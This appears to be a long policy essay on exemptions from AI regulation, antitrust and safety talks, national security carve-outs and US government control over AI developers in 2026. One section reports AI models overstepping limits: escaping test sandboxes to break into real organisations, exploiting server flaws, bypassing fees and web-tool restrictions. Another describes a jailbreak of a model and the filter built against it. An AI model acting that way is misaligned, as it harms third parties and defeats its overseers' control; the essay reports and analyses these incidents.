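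In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, even Anthropic, which had asked for more regulation of AI itself, welcomed the quicker permits. But the order can speed up only federal decisions. A data centre on private land may need few of these, and states and towns still control most zoning, water supply and connections to local power networks. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that federal regulators take charge of connecting very large users to the transmission grid. OpenAI (2025) praised the proposal and called the existing state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI.

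The administration has also relaxed rules for power stations. In April 2025 Trump exempted dozens of coal plants for two years from newer limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. He used a clause of the Clean Air Act that permits this if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In a separate order on coal the same day, he named AI data centres as one cause of the rising demand for electricity.

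The next month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used an emergency power to keep open a Michigan coal plant that its owner planned to close a week later. Such an order protects the owner from penalties if obeying it means breaking an environmental rule. Each order can last at most 90 days, but Wright renewed this one. These measures are only loosely connected to AI, because the plants supply homes and factories as well as data centres, and nobody can trace a particular ton of emissions to the training of a model.

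### Antitrust law and slowing down

Dario Amodei has asked for relief from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety and perhaps slow down. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Developers who jointly delayed their next models might break it, and a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

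Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, but Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A company can test its models, publish what it learns or pause on its own without a waiver, as OpenAI says it did in September. But if a company will pause only if its rivals do, it needs a commitment from them, and antitrust law makes seeking one risky.

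On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development. The subscribers will need more than those public statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs must present facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably take the suit as a warning against private meetings about the pace of development.

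In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that wanted to share methods of testing for biological dangers, but it cannot stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. In 2014 the federal antitrust authorities issued similar guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress went on to pass an exemption for such sharing in 2015.

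An agreement to delay models is harder to protect from antitrust claims than an exchange of test results, because antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November would raise this problem if the companies negotiated them privately. If Congress set the limits, companies could follow them without making an agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

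The industry has also sought antitrust relief to grow. Lima-Strong reports that in March 2025 NetChoice, a trade association, urged the administration to settle its antitrust cases against major AI investors, including the case over Google's search engine. A waiver limited to safety talks would not help Google in that case, but a general exemption for companies important to national security might help with both the talks and the case.

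### Exclusions that governments write for themselves

Governments have been more successful than companies at obtaining exemptions because they write the laws. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that excluded systems for military use only. During negotiations, member states widened the exclusion to cover national security, which the EU's treaties make the sole responsibility of each state.

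Article 2(3) of the final Act leaves member states' powers over national security intact, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work, so a private contractor can benefit. The Act also exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. The inclusion of contractors matters because the EU's highest court had held in 2020 that a government could not escape EU law merely by citing national security when it required telecommunications companies to retain their customers' data.

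The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's military exemption is supposed to deal with AI that has both civilian and military uses. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must comply with the Act, but the army's use of the system is exempt. If an army's system later goes to a police force, it comes under the Act. A developer therefore cannot exempt its main product by selling a copy to a defence ministry.

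A developer could, however, make a separate version of a civilian model for national security use. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude models for American national security customers that refuse less often when dealing with classified material. If a European intelligence agency bought a similar model solely for its own work, the system would fall outside the EU's AI Act, although much of it would come from a civilian model. Regulators would have the developer's tests of the civilian version, but those might be a poor guide to how the altered version behaves.

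The boundary between policing and national security is also vague, because the Act does not define national security. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and usually need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. An intelligence service that used the same software and cameras to protect national security would need no permission under the Act, though it would still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

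The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. A country may also choose not to apply the convention to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. This national security exclusion is wider than the EU's in one way, because an activity need not serve those interests exclusively. A shared model might therefore be exempt when a security agency uses it, even if the agency also uses it for civilian work.

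The United States exempts AI according to the function of the computer system it is part of. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI, but exempted AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines such a system as one that handles classified information, or that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, secret codes, military command, weapons, or other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. That last category excludes routine business systems such as payroll. If the Pentagon used one model both to check its unclassified payroll and to choose targets, the rules would apply only to the payroll work.

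Targeting is still subject to some rules. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security, which prohibits some uses and requires agencies to assess the risks of others. But a president can change such a framework without Congress, and a senior agency official can waive some of its safeguards, for example where they would seriously impede critical operations. In March 2025 Google urged the Trump administration to preserve the framework, and Anthropic encouraged it to use it.

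Governments have good reasons for some separate treatment, since an army can't publish a weapon's weaknesses or tell an enemy that a computer has identified him. But these are reasons for secrecy, which a government could preserve by having inspectors with security clearances enforce the rules. The exclusions in the EU Act and the convention instead remove the duties and let each government decide whether to replace them.

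### Requests and outcomes

| Rule | Who asked for relief | Reason given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google, the Trump administration | Many different laws would slow American developers in the race | Senate struck the moratorium 99–1; executive order in December 2025; no federal statute |
| Copyright limits on training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Chinese developers would use the data anyway (OpenAI); negotiations would be slow (Google) | No exemption in the 2025 plan; early rulings mostly favoured developers |
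| Possible export controls on open models | Meta | Chinese models would become the world standard | The July 2025 plan supported open models |
| Security approval for cloud software | OpenAI | Agencies needed AI sooner | Priority for some AI services from August 2025 |
| Environmental review of data centres | OpenAI; Google and Anthropic wanted faster permits | Shortage of power could cost the American lead | July 2025 order sped up federal permits |
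| Limits on coal plants | The Trump administration acted itself | Secure power supply, with AI raising demand | Two-year exemptions and emergency orders |
| Antitrust law | Amodei | Competitors need to discuss safety | Subscribers sued in September; most experts surveyed opposed a formal exemption |
| EU AI Act | Member states | National security is their own responsibility | Exclusively military, defence and national security uses excluded |
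| Council of Europe AI convention | Negotiating governments | Defence and national security | Defence excluded; national security optional |
| US rules on agencies' use of AI | The executive branch acted itself | National security systems have their own rules | National security systems excluded |

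## Do exemptions make a country safer?

People who want exemptions argue that rules take time and staff that a developer needs to stay ahead. A frontier developer can afford lawyers, but the engineers who can explain a model's behavior to a regulator are often the ones who would otherwise be building the next model. The burden grows if fifty states regulate separately, because they can set different deadlines, definitions and tests. A company can usually obey them all, and one that sells everywhere will usually follow the strictest, so one large state can set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. And if AI helps to build the next generation of AI, a month lost now could become a longer delay later, and repealing the rules would not recover the lost time.

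All of this is plausible. Whether it justifies an exemption depends on how much time the rules take and what protection the country gives up.

### What does compliance cost?

Most of the figures come from other industries. Abiri, a law professor who opposes deregulation, concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or other credit.

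He also cites cases in which rules or standards saved time. IBM reported that adopting data standards cut by 58 per cent the time needed to clear other companies' data for use in AI. Companies that tested new products under supervision in the British financial regulator's "sandbox" obtained authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.

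These examples support his case less than he suggests. IBM chose its standards and could drop any that wasted time. A sandbox gives selected companies special treatment, so its success could equally support a carefully limited exemption. A review of 9.9 months would take longer than the nine-month lead over China that one commentator estimated in 2026. None of the figures measures how many weeks a law adds to developing a frontier model, which is what an advocate of exemption most needs to know.

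### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the AI race matters and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He rejects the claims that it would bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, and concludes that countries all become more vulnerable when they drop their safeguards to get ahead of each other.

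Abiri disputes the promise of a lasting lead by citing how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Running a model of a given ability became 280 times cheaper in about two years, developers published many of their models, and researchers took their knowledge to new employers. Abiri infers that deregulation gives a few months' advantage but creates permanent risks.

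The test scores exaggerate the convergence, because no model can score above 100 per cent and the gap must shrink as both countries' models approach that limit. The American lead also seems to have grown since. But Abiri is right that the way knowledge spreads affects the value of speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rules lengthen each American generation of models from 10 months to 12. If a rival works independently and also takes 12 months, dropping the rules puts the rival two months further behind with every generation. If the rival copies each American model six months after its release, it stays six months behind whatever the rules are. Without the rules, those six months would be worth 0.6 of a generation instead of 0.5, a much smaller gain. An exemption therefore adds less to the lead the more China depends on American models, and a congressional report says it largely does.

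His rebuttal of the second promise, faster innovation, is persuasive insofar as it challenges the idea that rules always slow an industry down. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. He also cites a review of 58 studies; the review concluded that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

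But much of this argument relies on analogy. Abiri says that Tesla emerged from California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. That rule created demand for electric cars, whereas a rule requiring safety tests doesn't create demand for AI models. He also cites a survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, and 57 per cent said that clear regulation would do most to make the market grow. If investors want clarity, this finding supports a single national law at least as well as it supports fifty state laws, so it partly supports the companies' complaint.

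The third promise is that developing advanced AI first makes a country safer. Abiri tests this over three periods. In the near term, he worries about propaganda and cyberattacks. He wants labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms recommend content, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Within one to three years, he fears that models could help more people make biological weapons. In the longer term, he fears that a powerful system with the wrong goals might be impossible to recall.

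He is most convincing about decisions that nobody can reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no later law will get them back, so a review before release is worth much more than one afterwards. His argument about propaganda is weaker. One of his examples is a Russian intelligence unit that adapted a language model to run fake accounts. American labelling rules would not bind that unit, although they might help platforms spot its output.

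Abiri also responds to the argument that democracies must build AGI first to give it good values. He says that a rival could steal or adapt the result, and that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days. But the report he cites is about the first Llama model, in 2023, and Meta published Llama 3 openly. He answers the argument that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models by pointing to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments. They then continued their research for decades without a documented public health incident. This is a good precedent for controlled research, though the biologists did not think they were in an arms race.

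He offers little support for his claim that precautionary rules have few drawbacks if AGI never arrives. The claim assumes that the rules are well designed, and he admits that some are not. His argument also works better against sweeping deregulation than against narrow relief such as faster permits for power lines, which do not make it easier to build a biological weapon.

### Did regulation hold China back?

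China introduced binding rules on generative AI in August 2023. They required companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values" before offering such services to the public, while President Biden's AI order mostly required reports. Yet in January 2025, David Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and that the answer was "obviously not".

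Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules were in force, which is strong evidence against the claim that any binding rule makes a country lose the AI race. Eleven companies had obtained approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

The rules did cause some delay. According to Abiri, Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while it waited for approval. Baidu had presented the chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, so most of the wait came before the rules took effect. Uncertainty may therefore have caused more of the delay than compliance did. Abiri says most leading models were later approved within weeks.

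The comparison has limits. The Chinese rules apply to public services, so a company can keep training and testing a model while it waits. They mainly control political content, which may require less technical work than showing that a model can't help an attacker. Officials also softened the draft, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for truthful output. Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri uses China both as an example of regulatory sacrifice and as proof that strict rules are compatible with progress. Both can be true if Beijing is strict about speech and lenient about everything else, but then its record is weak evidence of how much strict safety rules would slow progress.

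No one can observe how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, and their shortage of chips probably affected their pace more. The American government could copy the least burdensome feature of the Chinese system by checking models before release without regulating earlier research, but this would miss dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

### How much risk should soldiers accept?

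Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a race can also change how much danger officials are willing to accept. They distinguish between risk tolerance, the amount of harm a society will put up with, and a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, proposed a limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, and wanted designers to aim for about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

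Starr thought experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no such public decision has been made about AI, so developers have set their own limits. A company may promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be.

Safety engineers usually grade protective systems more precisely, by how often the systems fail when needed. At the lowest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a system may fail up to 10 per cent of the time. At the highest, it may fail no more than 0.01 per cent of the time, or once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

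Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers have applied the term to general claims about a model, and an officer who sees the term may wrongly assume that the model meets a military standard. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for its type, but a model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can perform a specific task such as identifying a target.

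The security and accuracy of AI models matter to the people who rely on them in war. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. An enemy who corrupts the public data used to train a commercial model may also affect military models built on it. In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations despite evidence that such models handled Arabic poorly. A mistranslation can mislead another system that recommends targets. If four successive steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81 per cent of the time.

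Abiri cites a Belfer Center study which found that leaders of the American nuclear weapons programme went ahead with tests before they understood the danger from fallout. Governments set careful limits for civilian reactors during the Cold War, but they were more willing to take risks with weapons. This supports the warning about military AI, but it weakens Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that the arms race with the Soviet Union left safety standards intact.

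Waiting for a near-perfect system can also get soldiers killed if an imperfect one would detect incoming missiles better than the system already in use. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a reason to test for unusual failures, but a commander still has to compare the new system with whatever the troops would otherwise use.

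### From deregulation to subsidy

The AI Now Institute, where both Khlaaf and Myers West work, says the companies have expanded their use of the race with China as an argument. They previously invoked China mainly to resist rules, including a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Abiri gives an earlier example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

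The institute says the Biden administration then began to promote the industry as well, making data centres easier to build while restricting chip exports. The administration's support came with a few conditions, such as using renewable energy and meeting security requirements. The Trump administration removed conditions and increased the support. The institute argues that the leading companies may now seem "too strategically important" to fail, and that Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture announced in January 2025, arguably entrenches a small group of American companies. But the race has also cost some companies money. Nvidia and Oracle objected to the export controls because the controls closed off customers abroad.

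Protecting a few national champions can make a country less resilient. If most hospitals, banks and government offices depend on one model, a single flaw or a dispute with its owner can affect them all. The government may also hesitate to punish a company it can't replace. Supporters of national champions can reply that a large company can afford better security than a small one, and that a few sites are easier to guard than many.

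Relief from a rule that covers every company may help new competitors, because compliance often has a fixed cost, which is why Dodd-Frank hit small banks hardest. Small companies are already free of rules that apply only to frontier developers, so relief from those rules directly helps only the leaders, and subsidies for the same developers add to their advantage.

### When the model is the security problem

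In 2026, American AI models broke into other organisations' computers without help from a foreign government. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

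The models were doing exercises on fictional networks, and their instructions said they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor. One model continued after identifying its target as real, while a newer one stopped.

A fourth case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not notice it until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company partly blamed the models' "recklessness", their willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. That makes it harder to treat such behaviour as speculative, as Khlaaf and Myers West did in 2025.

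On 9 October, Anthropic reported milder incidents from tests and everyday use inside the company in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round token or fee requirements for accessing data. It also used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

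Anthropic said that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, and it told the White House and the relevant agencies about them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS says the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, ten months after President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws.

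The harm was small, and Anthropic deserves credit for looking. But when it contacted two of the organisations affected by the July cases, neither had noticed the intrusion. If a less open company had made the same mistakes, the government might never have found out. A duty to report such incidents would address this problem and take companies little time to meet.

Regulation might not have prevented the intrusions. They happened during safety tests, which many proposed laws would make more common. A law that required more tests without requiring developers to contain the models could increase the danger.

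Accidents also delay developers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. Suppose a containment rule delays a developer by two weeks a year, but lowers the yearly chance of an accident that stops work for 13 weeks from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The rule would prevent an average of 2.6 weeks of stoppage a year, so an exemption would slow the developer down. If the rule lowered the chance only to 20 per cent, it would prevent an average of 1.3 weeks, and an exemption would speed the developer up but make the organisations its models might break into less safe.

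## How much control do governments already have over AI developers?

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The government owned no part of the company, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that kept government testing of new models voluntary. Ownership is therefore a poor measure of how much control a government has over a developer.

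### From reporting to ownership

The Cairo Review predicts that the US government's control over AI developers will grow in three stages, with formal seizure as a last resort if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. The table pairs each degree of control with an older American example.

| Degree of control | What officials can do | Older example | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Learn what a company is building | Federal inspectors stationed at nuclear reactors | Voluntary testing before release |
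| Permission | Delay, limit or block a release | Approval of new medicines | The restriction on Claude Fable 5 |
| Integration | Reserve capacity and bring secret work into the company | Defence contractors | Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency |
| Ownership or management | Take profits, appoint executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Proposals only |

The last row combines two powers that a government can hold separately. In September 2008, a federal agency took over the powers of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies, and replaced their chief executives. Private investors kept their shares but no longer had any say in how the companies were run.

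Soft nationalisation covers the first three rows. A government has good reasons to prefer it to a takeover. Most of what a company like Google does has little to do with frontier models, and researchers could resign if the government took over. If officials can test a model, delay it and reserve computing power for the armed forces, they may see little point in paying for the rest of the business.

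Events have not followed the stages in order. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, but testing continued under voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements. Reporting, supposedly the earlier stage, was therefore still voluntary when the government restricted a model in June.

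The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards integration or beyond: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Anthropic's Mythos arguably crossed such a danger threshold, since the company thought the model too dangerous for general release. The government responded with testing and a temporary restriction, which is consistent with officials trying milder measures first.

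### The June executive order

The White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign the order in May, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main dispute with industry was over how long the government would get with a new model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on 30 days and signed the order on 2 June.

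The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The tests are classified. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they might be banks or power companies that need to repair their software before attackers get hold of a similar model. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

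The order rests on the president's general authority and creates no penalty for developers that don't take part. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But he did not forbid officials to impose such requirements under another law, and a separate clause preserves the powers that departments already have.

Another gap in the order is that the NSA tests models only for skill in cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, though CAISI could still examine it by agreement.

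By August, officials had finished the voluntary framework and shown it to a few companies, which agreed to it. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the public does not know which models are covered, where the threshold lies or who the trusted partners are. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold. The case for hiding the list of partners is much weaker, because early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable and a company left off the list cannot tell whether officials had good reasons.

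The arrangement may also become less voluntary. Several executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and constant consultation before any major launch. A developer that sells to the government and depends on it for building permits would need a strong reason to refuse.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

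Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

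In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

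Further testing supported the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If this is right, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers, who could use the other models. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models so others could repeat the comparison. Amazon, however, had no obvious interest in raising a false alarm about a company it had invested in.

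The Commerce Department used export law to send an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately requires a single company to get a licence before exporting something. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with this use. One rule Commerce cited covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and named no military intelligence use. Commerce also cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits better, but it still applies only to exports.

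When somebody in France asks Fable a question, the model stays on its servers, and the user sees only the answer, never the weights or source code. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, but only if the company "releases" it. Export officials have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 they explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

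The government's most promising reply concerns distillation, which means training a rival system on a model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the export rules still don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

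Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks an answer containing information needed to build a cyberweapon could count as controlled technology, whether or not the model itself does. This would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, which would also cover harmless requests such as a Canadian asking for a recipe. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

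A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may dismiss the case as moot. It could be some time before a court decides whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic trained a new filter to get its models back on the market. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for official research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic says that some of them continued earlier work. Still, it was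 in a poor position to bargain while its best product was off the market, and the government gained access that the June order had only invited developers to offer.

Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. That fed suspicions that the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, especially after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. OpenAI also had to limit the initial release of a new model that month. Both companies disliked these case-by-case decisions and wanted the government to write down a procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants Congress to set the terms.

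According to the Cairo Review, cloud companies such as Amazon may also become unofficial regulators, because frontier developers depend on a handful of them to train and run their models. These companies are well placed to notice misuse. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make AI models, so they might be quicker to report a competitor's faults than their own.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

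On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against models entering systems without permission, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

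Five days later, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part.

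A president can order his officials to coordinate without a statute. But he can't give a group like this the power to inspect a laboratory or block a model unless Congress has already given that power to one of the group's members. The members do have considerable powers of their own. Ferguson's agency can investigate AI companies for deceiving customers or breaking antitrust law, and Michael's department is a major customer. If the same few people discuss a developer's contracts and its legal troubles, the developer may find it hard to refuse a request even if nobody threatens it.

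Trump's announcement did not say how the Force relates to the ten-person board, or who has the final say if the NSA and CAISI disagree about a model. The Force's subject is also uncertain, because Trump's order on terminology gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI until Congress adopts a new one, and that definition is broad enough to include fairly ordinary software. He gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. If Congress wrote new powers over "super intelligence" without changing the definition, those powers might apply to a hospital's scheduling program as well as to a frontier model.

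### Shares in the companies

The precedent for a government stake is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025, the US government took nearly 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had been due to receive as grants. The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, and Intel's managers still run the company.

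After Trump expressed interest in similar stakes in AI developers in June 2026, OpenAI reportedly offered 5 per cent, which would have been worth $50 billion at the trillion-dollar valuations then under discussion. No frontier developer appears to have made such a deal by early December, and Bernie Sanders's bill has not become law.

If AI makes a few companies enormously rich while other people lose their wages, a public stake would let taxpayers share the gains without the state having to run the companies. But a stake can distort the government's judgement as a regulator even when it is too small to give the government control.

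Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and the other shareholders can always outvote it. A regulator then considers delaying the developer's next model for three months so that testers can look for a serious flaw. The delay would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm to the public. It would also send customers to rivals, cutting the developer's value by $100 billion and raising the rivals' combined value by the same amount.

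| Effect of the delay (invented figures) | Government owns no shares | Government owns 5% of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public avoided | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Change in the value of its shares | 0 | −$5 billion |
| Total from the government's point of view | +$2 billion | −$3 billion |

The delay is worthwhile in both cases, because rivals gain what the developer loses. But a government that owns shares in the developer appears to lose money by ordering the delay. It would also profit from restricting a competitor's model in the way Commerce restricted Fable. If it held 5 per cent of every developer instead, these gains and losses would cancel out, but it would lose money from any rule that made the whole industry less profitable.

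The US government already has this conflict of interest over chips. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and decides which chips Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD may sell to China. In 2025 both companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales there in return for export licences. That agreement would give a department that is supposed to stop dangerous exports a financial reason to approve them.

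An independent fund could hold the shares and stay separate from regulators, much as Norway's central bank manages the country's oil wealth. That would help with junior officials who have never thought about the fund, but less with a president who knew the public's stake had fallen by $5 billion and could dismiss the person responsible.

### Proposals in Congress

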